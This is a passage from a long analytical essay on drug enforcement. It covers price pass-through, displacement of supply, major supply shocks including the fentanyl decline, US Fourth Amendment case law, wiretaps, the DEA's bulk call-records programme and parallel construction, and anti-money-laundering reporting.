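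Economists call this additive pass-through. Under the alternative, multiplicative pass-through, a given percentage rise in price at one stage causes the same percentage rise at every later stage. This could happen if a dealer's main costs, such as the risk of theft by employees, depend on the drugs' value rather than their weight.

The choice between additive and multiplicative pass-through matters most for interdiction, because drugs are already worth much more at the border than at the farm. Caulkins and Reuter give the example of heroin that costs $50,000 a kilogram at the border and $500,000 on the street. If interdiction raises the border price to $75,000, the street price rises by 5% to about $525,000 under additive pass-through, but by 50% to $750,000 under multiplicative pass-through.

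American cocaine prices in the 1980s and early 1990s fitted the multiplicative version well. But prices were falling at every level of the trade, and a common cause, such as growing efficiency, could have lowered them all. Caulkins and Reuter left the question open and thought the answer might lie in between. They also pointed out that American cocaine prices move more closely with American heroin prices than with European cocaine prices, which suggests that conditions in the consuming country matter more than events on farms abroad.

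### Forty years of prices

The experience of the United States after 1980 suggests that tougher enforcement does not reliably raise prices. Caulkins and Reuter estimate that a cocaine seller's risk of prison was probably more than five times as high in 2005 as in 1985, while the price of pure cocaine had fallen to a quarter of its 1985 level.

*The temporal relationship between drug supply indicators* (Werb, Kerr and colleagues, 2013) compared long-term trends in drug price and purity using data from government monitoring systems. In the United States between 1990 and 2007, after adjusting for inflation and purity, the price of heroin fell by 81%, of cocaine by 80% and of cannabis by 86%. Prices in Europe and Australia mostly fell too, while seizures generally rose. The American figure for cocaine looks too steep, since in Caulkins and Reuter's series the price hardly changed during the 1990s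 and fell by about a quarter between 2000 and 2007. Part of the gap may come from the starting year, because a shortage had pushed prices up in 1990.

Cocaine prices could fall even if enforcement was pushing them up, because other things were changing too. In the 1980s the cocaine trade was growing fast and finding cheaper ways to work. Between 1988 and 2000 the number of regular users shrank by about a third, and the trade probably became less violent as its members aged, so dealers needed less compensation for danger. Ilyana Kuziemko and Steven Levitt estimated in 2004 that cocaine would have become even cheaper if the United States had not imprisoned so many more dealers.

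*Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?* (Pollack and Reuter, 2014) accepts that prohibition itself makes drugs far more expensive. But its review of the research found little evidence that a higher risk of arrest, prison or seizure raises prices even at the level of the trade that police target, let alone on the street. The studies were few and had serious problems, so they do not rule out an effect. Still, governments imprisoned hundreds of thousands of people on the assumption that there was one. Caulkins and Reuter concluded that a basic level of enforcement achieves most of what prohibition can achieve, and that the United States could halve its population of 500,000 drug prisoners with only modest effects on price and use.

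World cocaine output has also grown. According to NDTV's *Global Drugs Production At 3,708 Tonnes, 34% Jump From 2022*, the UN's drugs office put production at 3,708 tonnes in 2023. Police and customs officers seized a record 2,275 tonnes that year, 68% more than four years earlier. Much of what they seize is diluted, while the production figure is for pure cocaine, so dividing one figure by the other would overstate the share of supply they stopped. Despite growing seizures, the number of cocaine users rose from 17 million to 25 million in ten years.

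The World Drug Report published in June 2026 showed a further increase in cocaine production and in coca and opium poppy, according to IDPC's *Documenting failure, avoiding solutions* (2026). The report counted 331 million users of any illegal drug in 2024, up from a little under 250 million a decade before. Population growth explains some of that increase, but the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used drugs also rose, from 5.2% to 6.2%, as UN News (2026) reported, while the number of cocaine users stayed at about 25 million. Enforcement continued during this period, and UNODC (2026) estimates that about 5.9 million people came into formal contact with the criminal justice system over drug offences in 2024, about two thirds of them for use or possession.

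### Where the trade goes

Police have often succeeded locally in breaking up smuggling groups, closing routes and clearing fields. But the total supply kept growing, mainly because of displacement, as the trade shifted to other groups, routes and fields. Jonathan Caulkins told Inter-American Dialogue (2026) that traffickers treat a big seizure as a cost of business, and that "they can usually just replace it".

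The coca trade shows how this works across a continent. In the 1990s the Peruvian air force, with American help, began intercepting planes that carried coca paste to Colombia. Coca growing fell in Peru in the middle of the decade and in Bolivia towards its end, but Colombian farmers planted enough to make up the difference. The regional total began to fall only in 2002, under Plan Colombia, the American-backed military and spraying campaign, and has since passed its old level. The heroin supply has moved even further. Caulkins and Reuter noted that over 25 years the main supplier to the United States was at different times Mexico, South America, South-West Asia and South-East Asia.

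Smuggling routes shift as easily as farms. Miami was a main entry point for cocaine in 1980, but by 1990 smugglers had mostly moved to the Mexican border. Routes are also shifting in Europe, where cocaine seizures rose sevenfold between 2014 and 2023. In 2024 traffickers relied less on large shipments hidden in fruit containers, according to UNRIC's *Europe, the world's second-largest market for cocaine* (2026), and the trade spread from the big North Sea ports to small ones in southern Europe.

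Displacement is easy because many people can do the work. More than two million Afghans grew or harvested opium in the mid-2000s. International smuggling involves far fewer people, but plenty of competent ones are ready to enter. Newcomers learn the trade mostly by working for an existing dealer, so they can take some time to fill a gap, and this delay explains enforcement's temporary successes.

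Buyers can also switch from one drug to another. When Australian heroin ran short in 2001, many people who injected it turned to cocaine. Two months into the shortage, police in New South Wales recorded about three times as many cocaine incidents as usual, according to the study *Was an increase in cocaine use among injecting drug users*. Incidents went back down within about a year, so the switch did not last.

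### Does prohibition breed stronger drugs?

Some critics of prohibition argue that enforcement also moves the market towards more potent drugs. In 1986 the cannabis campaigner Richard Cowan called this the "iron law of prohibition", and summed it up as harder enforcement producing harder drugs. The reasoning is that a smuggler's chance of getting caught depends largely on bulk, so a drug with more doses per kilogram costs less per dose to smuggle. Kleiman suspected that American patrols against marijuana, which is bulky, may have persuaded smugglers to carry cocaine instead.

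Fentanyl looks like a good example of why enforcement did not end supply. It is roughly 50 times as strong as heroin by weight, chemists can make it anywhere without growing poppies, and a year's supply for a town fits in a parcel. In the United States it replaced heroin, first in the east and then across the country.

The timing of fentanyl's takeover fits less well. Chemists first made the drug around 1960, when heroin had already been illegal in America for decades, but it took over only after about 2013. The takeover did not follow a rise in enforcement against dealers either, since American arrests for sale and manufacture were falling while fentanyl spread. Cheaper synthesis, Chinese suppliers who sold online, and the many people who had become dependent on prescription painkillers help explain the timing.

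The iron law of prohibition, which holds that bans push markets toward more potent drugs, also does not easily explain differences between countries. Most of western Europe has the same treaties and broadly similar bans, but its users stayed with heroin through the 2010s. Fentanyl did take over in Estonia in the early 2000s, but only after heroin had run short. Cannabis has also become stronger in American states where it is legal, so potency can rise simply because customers like it.

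A weaker version of the law still holds. Prohibition gives smugglers a lasting reason to prefer compact drugs, and a shortage of the usual drug may help a stronger one enter the market. But we can't predict from either of these when a replacement will appear or whether it will be an opioid. In American cities where fentanyl arrived early, dealers have since mixed it with strong sedatives such as xylazine, which many users dislike.

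### When supply did fall

The Taliban made the largest cuts in supply. In July 2000, when they controlled most of Afghanistan, they banned opium growing, and UN surveys recorded a fall in poppy fields from about 82,000 hectares to 8,000 in one year. The reduction lasted one season. An American-led invasion removed the Taliban at the end of 2001, and farmers planted about 74,000 hectares for 2002. Heroin takes time to reach Europe and traders had stored opium, so the effect on users was delayed and hard to measure. Caulkins and Reuter thought the ban had affected European prices, and noted that British heroin became markedly less pure in 2003, around the time a long rise in heroin dependence there ended. They could not tell whether the shortage caused this. Some observers suspected the Taliban of trying to raise the value of their own stocks, in which case the ban might not have lasted even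 without the invasion.

The Taliban returned to power in 2021 and banned poppy again in April 2022, and this time the ban lasted. UN surveys found 233,000 hectares of poppy in 2022, under 11,000 in 2023 and about 10,000 in 2025. The ban has affected drug users abroad much less than Afghan farmers, many of whom lost their main income. UN researchers estimated that opium stocks at the end of 2022 could meet demand until about 2027, and Myanmar became the largest grower.

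*High temporal resolution monitoring of illicit drug consumption across England*, which measured drug traces in sewage, found that heroin use dipped in May 2022 and recovered by the end of the year. The Taliban's ban probably did not cause the dip, because they had announced it only weeks earlier and let farmers finish that spring's harvest. Later evidence points to a more serious shortage. Zohar's summary of the 2026 World Drug Report describes a collapse in heroin supply, with new synthetic drugs filling the gap.

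Australia's heroin shortage affected users faster than either Afghan ban. Heroin became scarce in all the main cities around January 2001. The price of a gram of pure heroin rose from 750 dollars in 2000 to 2,250 in 2001, and was still 1,500 in 2003. Overdoses fell by as much as 80% within three months. The worst of the shortage was over by about April, but several years later the price was still higher and the purity lower than in the 1990s, according to *Using intervention time series analyses to assess the effects of imperfectly identifiable natural events*.

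The cause of Australia's heroin shortage is still in dispute. Three large seizures in 2000 involved one smuggling organisation that supplied Australia and Canada. Neither the 126 kilograms that police took in Bangkok nor the 100 in Vancouver seems to have affected any market. But the Vancouver case led investigators to a front company in Fiji, and in October they closed it and seized another 357 kilograms. Australian police believed that they had removed key people and a method of concealment, and some analysts think that Asian traffickers then looked for easier customers. Others doubt that police caused the shortage. *Identification and quantification of change in Australian illicit drug markets* (Gilmour, Koch and colleagues, 2006) found that the shortage was the most important single source of variation in the drug market of New South Wales. Australia is an island that produces almost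 no heroin, which makes its supply lines easier to cut.

The best-measured case of precursor control began in May 1995, when the US Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two companies that it believed supplied more than half of the chemicals for the country's methamphetamine. In *The War on Drugs*, Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia (2009) tracked the effects using police, hospital and treatment records, chiefly from California. The price tripled and purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions for amphetamines fell by half and admissions for treatment by 35%, but violent and property crime did not clearly fall.

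The price was back to normal within four months, and most of the other measures had nearly recovered within eighteen months. Producers had found other sources. The evidence of cause is stronger here than for Australia, because the date of the intervention is known and the market reacted at once. Researchers can easily miss a shock this short. In Caulkins and Reuter's yearly averages, the tripling appears as a rise of 59%.

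Such pauses can do lasting good, because some users enter treatment and some young people pass the age at which most users start. Caulkins and Reuter counted four occasions, including the Australian one, on which a fast-spreading drug stopped spreading around the time of a major shortage, but they could not establish what would have happened without the shortages.

### The fall in fentanyl deaths

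American opioid deaths fell from about 79,000 in 2023 to 53,800 in 2024, and partial data for 2025 show a further fall. In January 2026 Kasey Vangelov, Peter Reuter and others argued in *Science* that the main cause was a disruption of the global fentanyl supply rather than any change in treatment or prevention (reported in Maryland Today's *Study global fentanyl supply disruption led to drop in opioid overdose deaths*). They suggested that the Chinese government had cracked down on sellers of precursors. Reuter is an economist known for doubting that efforts to reduce supply work. If he and his coauthors are right, this was the most valuable supply reduction on record.

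Several kinds of evidence suggest that the supply of fentanyl fell. The purity of fentanyl powder tested by the Drug Enforcement Administration dropped from about 25% in 2023 to 11% by the end of 2024. The agency also reported signs that Mexican cartels were having trouble getting some precursors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Reduced fentanyl supply likely contributed to drop in US overdoses*. Deaths fell in Canada as well as in the United States. Users also complained of scarcity. In *Has there been an interruption in fentanyl supply?*, Vangelov and Reuter found the word "drought" in 18 of 13,682 threads on a Reddit forum about fentanyl before July 2023 and in 143 of 3,993 afterwards. Reuter told EMS1 that falling demand was an unlikely explanation, because it should have lowered the price.

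The main challenge came in September, when Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026), in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, repeated the comparison of purity and deaths for each of the country's four main regions. They reasoned that if purity drives deaths, deaths should have risen when purity did. Yet between July 2022 and September 2023, while measured purity doubled, the death rate fell by 45% in the Midwest, 20% in the Northeast and 15% in the South. It rose only in the West, by 9%. They also found that deaths tracked consumer price inflation more closely than they tracked purity, although nobody thinks inflation causes overdoses. Because many things rose and fell together after the pandemic, a simple correlation between purity and deaths is weak evidence that one causes the other.

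Their criticism weakens the *Science* paper's main statistic more than its conclusion. Dasgupta and colleagues showed that the purity figures are unreliable, partly because government laboratories concentrated in 2023 and 2024 on wholesale seizures, which are purer than street drugs. But if purity rose in 2023 partly because of that change in sampling, we can infer little about the real drug supply from the fact that deaths did not rise too. Once purity fell, deaths dropped by between 44% and 49% in all four regions within a year. Such a uniform fall suggests a national cause, which could be a supply shock or a broad recovery from the pandemic.

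Other evidence is divided. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* reports weaker fentanyl exposure among patients, based on urine tests that do not depend on what police seize. But *Proportion of Fentanyl Reports in Illicit Drug Seizures and Opioid Mortality* (Dahlen, Lei and colleagues, 2026) found that fentanyl's share of drug seizures fell only from 28.8% to 23.2% while deaths halved, and that this fall was associated with just 9% of the decline in deaths. That study measured how often fentanyl was found, regardless of its strength, so it would miss most of a fall in purity.

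The fall in overdose deaths has other plausible explanations besides a fentanyl shortage. *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* points out that fewer Americans were becoming dependent on opioids, and that a model published in 2022 had predicted that deaths would peak in 2023. Naloxone, which reverses overdoses, became much easier to get, and many users switched from injecting to smoking. Deaths involving stimulants also fell, which a fentanyl shortage explains only where people were taking both drugs.

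A supply shock probably contributed to the fall in deaths, especially after the middle of 2023, but deaths had begun to fall earlier in much of the country, and the shock's share of the decline is unknown. It is also strange that the shock has lasted so long. Methamphetamine producers got around the loss of their precursors within months, and Partnership to End Addiction notes that the *Science* paper does not explain why fentanyl producers have not done the same, for instance by buying precursors from India.

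### Where enforcement did end a market

In each of these cases the drug already had a mass market. Caulkins and Reuter argued that enforcement works much better against a small market, where buyers and sellers have trouble finding each other and even a few police officers can make each sale risky. As the market grows, the same amount of enforcement makes each sale less risky. If sales grow tenfold and enforcement only fivefold, the risk on each sale halves, which attracts more sellers. In most models, a market's growth becomes very hard to reverse once it reaches perhaps a tenth or a fifth of its eventual size.

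LSD may be a success of this kind. Its supply dried up around 2001 after a few key producers were imprisoned, though the decline of the rock tours where dealers had met their customers also contributed. Methamphetamine was popular on the American west coast long before it was common in Missouri, and enforcement may have caused some of the delay. A market that never forms leaves almost no data, so nobody can tell how many drugs police have stopped in this way and how many had little appeal.

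Enforcement has very rarely ended a large market. Communist China suppressed opium in the 1950s, and an armed movement that controlled the main opium region of Myanmar drastically cut production there between 1998 and 2007. Caulkins and Reuter considered the degree of coercion used in both cases incompatible with even modest civil rights, and they knew of no democratic government that had achieved the same result.

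## Searches, communications surveillance and financial monitoring

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution is the main limit on how police look for drug sales that nobody reports. It forbids unreasonable searches and lets a judge issue a search warrant only on "probable cause", meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime. Courts enforce it mostly through the exclusionary rule, which generally bars prosecutors from using evidence that police obtained illegally.

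Drug defendants have a strong reason to challenge the search that found the drugs, because the prosecution usually fails without them. A robbery prosecution may still succeed after some evidence is excluded, because the victim can testify. A large part of modern American search law comes from drug defendants' appeals.

### How drug cases loosened the rules

In 1978 police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, received an anonymous letter accusing a couple named Gates of dealing drugs. It predicted that the wife would drive to Florida and that the husband would fly down and drive the car back loaded with drugs. Detectives confirmed part of the story, a judge issued a warrant, and police found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the car. Under the Supreme Court's older test, police relying on a tip had to show the judge both how the informant knew and why he should be believed, and an anonymous letter could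 hardly do either. The Court dropped that test in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983). A judge may now weigh all the circumstances and needs only a "fair probability" that the evidence is there.

*Gates* had made warrants easier to get, and *United States v. Leon* (1984) made prosecutors much less likely to lose evidence when a warrant turned out to be invalid. Police in Burbank, California, had acted on a tip from an informant of unproven reliability, and lower courts later found that their warrant application did not establish probable cause. The Supreme Court let prosecutors use the drugs anyway, because the officers had reasonably relied on a warrant signed by a judge. The rule does not protect officers who mislead the judge, or whose application is so weak that no reasonable officer would rely on the warrant.

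Other cases concerned what police may do without a warrant. Officers in Santa Clara, California, had a tip about marijuana in a back garden but could not see over its two fences, so they flew over it in a private plane at 1,000 feet. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), the Court held by five votes to four that looking down from public airspace is not a search.

In *Florida v. Bostick* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a police practice of boarding long-distance buses and asking passengers for permission to search their bags. Florida's highest court had in effect banned the practice. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that such an encounter is lawful if a reasonable person would feel free to refuse. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, thought few passengers would feel free to refuse with armed officers standing over them in the aisle and the bus about to leave.

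*Whren v. United States* (1996) probably affected the most people. Plainclothes drug officers in Washington became suspicious of a truck that waited too long at a stop sign. They stopped it when it turned without signalling, and one of them saw crack cocaine in a passenger's hands. The defendants argued that the traffic offence was a pretext, but the Court held unanimously that an officer with probable cause to believe a driver has broken a traffic law may stop the car, whatever the officer's real motive. Almost every driver breaks some traffic rule before long, so an officer who wants to stop a particular car usually needs only to follow it. The officer can then ask for consent to search it.

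### Is there a drug exception?

Pilon, in *Tenants, Students, and Drugs*, accused the Supreme Court of repeatedly making a "drug exception" to the Constitution. Justice Marshall had used the phrase in a 1989 dissent about drug tests for railway workers, insisting that the Constitution contains no such exception. Vitiello, in *The End of the War on Drugs, the Peace Dividend*, argues more broadly that the drug war profoundly eroded the Fourth Amendment, and quotes Harry Edwards, a federal appeals judge who voiced growing concern about the erosion at the time. Krasnow (1992), in *To Stop the Scourge*, also found that the anti-drug effort had changed search law.

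Taken literally, a drug exception would mean that police may do things in drug cases that they may not do in others. That isn't what the five cases above established. Their rules apply to every kind of crime. On the day the Court decided *Leon*, it applied the same rule to a murder case, *Massachusetts v. Sheppard*. The Court has also ruled against the police in several drug cases:

| Case | What police did | What the Court decided |
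|---|---|---|
| *Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000) | stopped cars at roadblocks to look for drugs | roadblocks for ordinary crime control are unconstitutional |
| *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) | aimed a heat sensor at a house to detect growing lamps | using a device that the public does not generally have to learn about the inside of a home is a search |
| *United States v. Jones* (2012) | tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days | attaching a tracker to a car to gather information is a search |
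| *Florida v. Jardines* (2013) | took a drug dog onto a front porch | bringing a dog to the door to sniff for evidence is a search |
| *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015) | held a driver for seven or eight minutes after a traffic stop so that a dog could sniff the car | police may not prolong a stop for this without reasonable suspicion |

*Edmond* is the hardest of these to reconcile with a drug exception. Indianapolis police had stopped 1,161 cars at six roadblocks and made 104 arrests, 55 of them for drugs. The Court had already approved roadblocks to catch drunk drivers, and others near the border to find illegal immigrants. Police may therefore stop every car on a road to look for alcohol but not to look for cocaine, the reverse of what Pilon's phrase implies. *Jones* also helped people suspected of other crimes. Five justices wrote or joined separate opinions expressing concern about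 long-term tracking itself. The Court built on those opinions in a 2018 robbery case, *Carpenter v. United States*, which required a warrant for a week's worth of phone location records.

The rule on drug-detection dogs comes close to an exception. In *United States v. Place* (1983) the Court held that a dog's sniff of luggage is not a search, because it reveals only whether something illegal is inside. Vitiello's first example of a cutback is the Court's treatment of these dogs. The rule formally covers any contraband, including explosives, but police use it overwhelmingly for drugs. *Jardines* and *Rodriguez* restrict where and when a dog may sniff but do not change the basic rule.

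The loosening may instead reflect a more conservative Court, which might have relaxed the rules in whatever cases came before it. *Sheppard* fits that explanation. *The Blueing of America* points out that Republican presidents had appointed eleven justices since the late 1960s, and that over the same period drug cases flooded the courts, many or most of them raising search questions. But the type of case matters too, because burglary investigations don't often require police to fly over gardens or question a busload of passengers. Without drug enforcement, the Court would have had fewer occasions to approve such methods.

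Drug cases therefore did not produce a literal drug exception, though the dog cases come partly close to one. But many of the cases in which the Court widened police powers in general came from drug enforcement. None of the five decisions limiting police powers overruled any of the five earlier decisions widening them, so this is at least a partial ratchet. For people who have nothing to do with drugs, this general widening is arguably worse than a true drug exception would have been, because the wider powers apply to them too.

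### Wiretaps

Congress authorized court-ordered wiretaps in 1968. An investigator has to convince a judge that ordinary methods have failed or are unlikely to work, and each order lasts at most 30 days unless the judge extends it. Police at first used wiretaps mainly against illegal gambling and later mainly against drug crime, both of which people rarely report.

The figures below come from the federal courts' annual wiretap counts. U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* gives the totals for 2015 and 2025. The other figures come from Privacy SOS for 2012, Drug Policy Facts' *Total Number of Wiretaps for Drug Offenses in the US* for 2019, and U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2021* for 2021. The rounded totals are calculated from the shares.

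| Year | All reported wiretaps | Drugs the most serious offence | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | about 3,400 | 2,967 | 87 |
| 2015 | 4,148 | 3,292 | 79 |
| 2019 | about 3,200 | 1,266 | 39 |
| 2021 | about 2,200 | 1,135 | 51 |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 887 | 51 |

Much of the steep apparent fall in the share may come from how offences are labelled, because the table counts only the most serious offence on each application. In 2019 another 13% of applications listed "conspiracy" as the most serious offence, and many of those conspiracies probably involved drugs. A broader measure, which also includes applications that cite drugs together with other offences, gives 76% for 2019 and 83% for 2025, so drugs are still the main reason American police tap phones.

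Wiretap applications with drugs as the most serious offence, on the other hand, did fall, by 73% between 2015 and 2025. The last year may overstate the decline. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) reported 1,157 wiretaps in 2024 and 416 in 2025, and explained that it had been clearing a backlog in 2024. Encryption may account for part of the longer trend. Investigators met it in 525 of the wiretaps reported in 2025 and could not read the messages in 486 of them. Wiretaps are also expensive, at about $93,000 on average. These counts exclude national security surveillance, and the police power to wiretap has not narrowed even though it is used less often.

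In Australia, drug enforcement opened the way to a general wiretapping power more directly. Until 1979 federal law allowed phone tapping only for national security. The Telecommunications (Interception) Act of that year let federal police tap phones too, but only to investigate drug trafficking. In 1987 parliament extended the power to murder, kidnapping and other serious crimes, and made it available to state police. The extension was also partly a response to a royal commission, which had recently found that police in New South Wales had been tapping phones illegally for years. The American act of 1968, by contrast, covered many offences from the start.

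### Twenty years of call records

Call records show which numbers were in contact, when and for how long, but not what people said. Investigators can get them much more easily than a wiretap. The Supreme Court held in a 1979 robbery case that the Fourth Amendment does not protect the numbers a person dials. If call records are "relevant or material" to a drug investigation, the DEA can demand them with an administrative subpoena, which it issues without going to a judge.

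From the early 1990s to 2013, the Drug Enforcement Administration used administrative subpoenas to collect records of almost all calls from the United States to a long list of foreign countries, whoever made them. USA Today's *U.S. secretly tracked billions of calls for decades* revealed the scale of the programme to the public in April 2015. It relied on more than a dozen current and former officials, most of them anonymous. The official account is the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Use of Administrative Subpoenas* (2019), which still has many passages blacked out.

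According to USA Today, informants and undercover agents had not been enough to break the Colombian cartels, so in the 1980s the DEA turned to the cartels' phone traffic. It had more records than it could analyse, so the Pentagon lent it two supercomputers and analysts who had tracked Soviet military units by their communications. In June 1992 the heads of the DEA and the FBI signed an agreement with senior officials from the Justice and Defense departments, and the bulk collection began in 1993.

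The DEA drew up a list of countries with a "nexus to drugs". One official said the list had 116 countries at its peak, with Canada, Mexico and Italy on it at various times. The agency ordered phone companies to hand over the records of every call to those countries and kept the records for two years. An investigator could then request a search on a suspect's number. If staff found "reasonable articulable suspicion" connecting the number to an active case, analysts searched the database for everyone who had been in contact with that number.

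The legal basis was weak. The statute requires records to be relevant to an investigation, but the DEA collected millions of records before it knew whether any were relevant. "We knew we were stretching the definition," a former official told USA Today. The Inspector General found only one legal memorandum from the programme's first twelve years. The DEA's acting head had ordered it in 1999 to counter the FBI's chief lawyer, who thought the subpoenas were defensible but on "uncertain legal ground". The memorandum barely discussed the two court decisions that cast the most doubt on such searches. In 2005 Justice Department lawyers cited those decisions and got the DEA to drop a different proposal, but nobody reconsidered the phone programme.

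No court ever tested the programme directly. None of the companies challenged a subpoena, and when a company refused to cooperate, the DEA chose not to sue because a lawsuit would have exposed the programme. Only four members of Congress received a briefing on it in its first thirteen years.

Investigators also used the collection outside drug cases. They used it after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 to help rule out foreign involvement, and later in a case about exporting electrical equipment to Iran. By 2012 the DEA had widened the "nexus to drugs" to include countries where drug money was funding terrorism. The agency had assured phone companies in its subpoenas that it would use the data only for drug enforcement. The Inspector General could not establish how often the DEA used the data for other purposes, because the agency had no practical way to count.

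In a similar but smaller programme between 2008 and 2013, the DEA subpoenaed sellers of a product, whose name is blacked out in the Inspector General's review, for details of everyone who bought it. The DEA gathered tens of thousands of purchase records and credited the programme with 131 arrests, a figure the Inspector General thought was probably too high. At the time of the review, the DEA still held the data and had no plan to delete it.

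### The link to counterterrorism

After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk to look for terrorists. Its programme resembled the earlier one run by the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Officials relied on a very broad reading of "relevant" for both, and analysts needed reasonable articulable suspicion before searching either set of records. A former Justice Department official told USA Today that he and others had briefed NSA lawyers several times, and called the foundation of the NSA programme a "mirror image" of the DEA's. Stewart Baker, once the NSA's chief lawyer, considered the DEA's collection the precursor to the NSA's.

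This is good evidence that the drug programme supplied a model. It is much weaker evidence that the NSA would have held back without one, given the pressure on it in late 2001. The NSA also went further by collecting calls within the United States, though it searched its records far less often. It ran about 300 searches in 2012, while the DEA typically ran that many in a day, according to former officials. Just Security's *The DEA's Bulk Collection Program* points out that defenders of both programmes often argued that a bulk phone database could have exposed the September 11 plot, even though the government already had one at the time.

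The DEA's collection ended because the NSA's became public. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked details of the NSA programme in June 2013, and on 5 August the Justice Department had the DEA suspend its own. The Inspector General found no document giving the reason. Officials told USA Today that the department could not defend both programmes, since it was justifying the NSA's by national security needs that went beyond ordinary policing. The DEA asked to restart, and government lawyers asked how it interpreted "relevant or material". The agency had relied on those words for twenty years, but it replied that it would need a couple of months to research the case law. It withdrew the request in August 2014.

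By then the DEA had another method, which is to send phone companies regular subpoenas for the records of particular suspect numbers, sometimes more than a thousand numbers a day. Agents say this takes a day or more, while the old database took minutes. According to Just Security, the new method achieved the same ends, but one former DEA official said that losing the database had a major impact on investigations.

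The DEA still had access to other large collections of records. It is a major customer of Hemisphere, a scheme in which a phone company searches its own records of billions of calls in response to subpoenas about specific targets. The Inspector General described Hemisphere as still active in 2019. The Intercept (2015) reported that the DEA could also search billions of records that intelligence agencies had gathered, most of them without a subpoena or warrant.

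This was a real retreat, since the Justice Department told Reuters that the DEA had deleted its bulk call records. But it happened because of a leak about the NSA, not because the drug problem had eased. It is also easy to reverse. Congress banned the NSA's bulk collection of call records in 2015, but the Inspector General found in 2019 that no formal rule stopped the DEA from resuming its own.

### Concealing where a case began

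In August 2013 Reuters reporters Shiffman and Cooke revealed how the DEA kept such sources out of court. Its Special Operations Division passes tips to agents across the country. The ABA Journal's *DEA unit funnels intelligence info to agents* lists foreign intercepts, informants, foreign governments and domestic wiretaps as sources of these tips, and the phone database is another. An internal document instructed agents not to mention the division in their reports, affidavits, testimony or conversations with prosecutors. They were to find the same information again using "normal investigative techniques", a practice the agency calls parallel construction.

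Suppose a search of call records suggests that a truck is carrying cocaine. The division tells local officers where to find it. They follow it until the driver changes lanes without signalling, stop it as *Whren* allows, and have a dog sniff it while they write the ticket. The official record starts with the traffic offence. The defendant never learns about the database, so he cannot argue that the government built it illegally.

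Two senior DEA officials told Reuters that the practice was lawful and that agents used it almost daily. Nancy Gertner, a former federal judge, found it more troubling than the NSA's collection. Democracy Now! reported that she accepted special rules for national security but thought that in ordinary criminal cases it sounded as if agents were "phonying up investigations".

The Inspector General took a position between the two. Police have long confirmed confidential tips by ordinary means, and an officer who applies for a warrant need not reveal everything he knows. But the law can require prosecutors to give the defence certain evidence, and they cannot do that if agents hide it from them. The DEA denied using the practice to get around this duty, and the Inspector General did not check. The review did find training materials stating that agents could not share the products of the phone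 programme with prosecutors. Nobody outside the government knows how many convictions began this way.

### From drug money to terrorist money

American financial monitoring is older than the modern drug war. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made banks keep customer records and report cash transactions above $10,000. According to *Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024), a history and assessment of the system by a lawyer and an economist, Congress was concerned with tax evasion, insider trading and organised crime. Congress has never raised the threshold, which would be roughly $80,000 in today's money, so inflation has steadily extended the law to transactions of lower real value. In a 1976 case about untaxed whiskey, the Supreme Court held that customers have no Fourth Amendment interest in their banks' records.

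The drug war then enlarged the system considerably. The Money Laundering Control Act of 1986 made moving criminal money a federal crime in itself, mainly to reach people who helped the drug trade by handling its cash. It also banned splitting a large deposit into several small ones to avoid the reporting rule, and it gave the government new powers to confiscate property. Research that Judge and Kashyap cite shows that in the 1990s prosecutors often added laundering charges to low-level drug cases, which made the sentences much longer.

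The 1988 trafficking convention spread these rules abroad. It requires each party to make laundering a crime and to let its courts order banks to produce records, and a party may not cite bank secrecy as a reason to refuse. In July 1989 the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, set up the Financial Action Task Force to coordinate the work, citing the devastating scale of the drug problem. The following year the task force issued forty recommendations, including that banks identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. It extended the recommendations beyond drug money in 1996.

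These recommendations are not a treaty and are not binding. Governments send teams to assess one another, and the task force publishes lists of countries that fall short. Banks elsewhere become wary of dealing with a listed country, so it loses business. Ferwerda (2018) observes in *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy* that almost every country now has a system based on the recommendations.

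After September 2001 governments began using the system against terrorism. That October the task force added terrorist financing to its remit, and the United States passed the Patriot Act, which extended the duties to more businesses and raised the penalties. Banks had long fought off a duty to investigate their customers, but now they accepted it with little resistance. The new task was quite different from looking for drug money, which is already the product of a crime when it reaches a bank. Terrorist money may be legally earned wages until someone spends it on an attack, so to catch it a bank has to guess what a customer intends to do.

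Judge and Kashyap call this history "a largely one-way ratchet", with some efforts at rebalancing. Drugs drove only part of it, since the system began with other crimes and later expanded greatly because of terrorism. The powers added in response to terrorism have also been used against other crimes. A section of the Patriot Act lets investigators have thousands of financial institutions search for a suspect's accounts. Investigators made 1,065 such requests in the 2025 fiscal year, 58 for terrorism and 1,007 for money laundering, according to the *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury office that collects financial institutions' reports. In June 2025, FinCEN also used a new fentanyl law to take action against three Mexican financial firms.

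### What the reports achieve

American banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, about 13,000 a day, along with 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions. Nearly all of the cash reports concern lawful business. More than 460 agencies can search the database of reports directly, and officials ran 63.9 million searches that year.

The reports are more useful for building cases than for finding them. In 88.6% of the investigations that the tax service's criminal branch opened that year, the main suspect appeared in at least one report, but only 11.7% of the investigations started from a report. The higher figure is hard to interpret, because cash reports are so common that many people with cash businesses would appear in them. About nine in ten respondents to a FinCEN survey of its users called the data valuable, but FinCEN warned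 that the low response rate limited the usefulness of the results.

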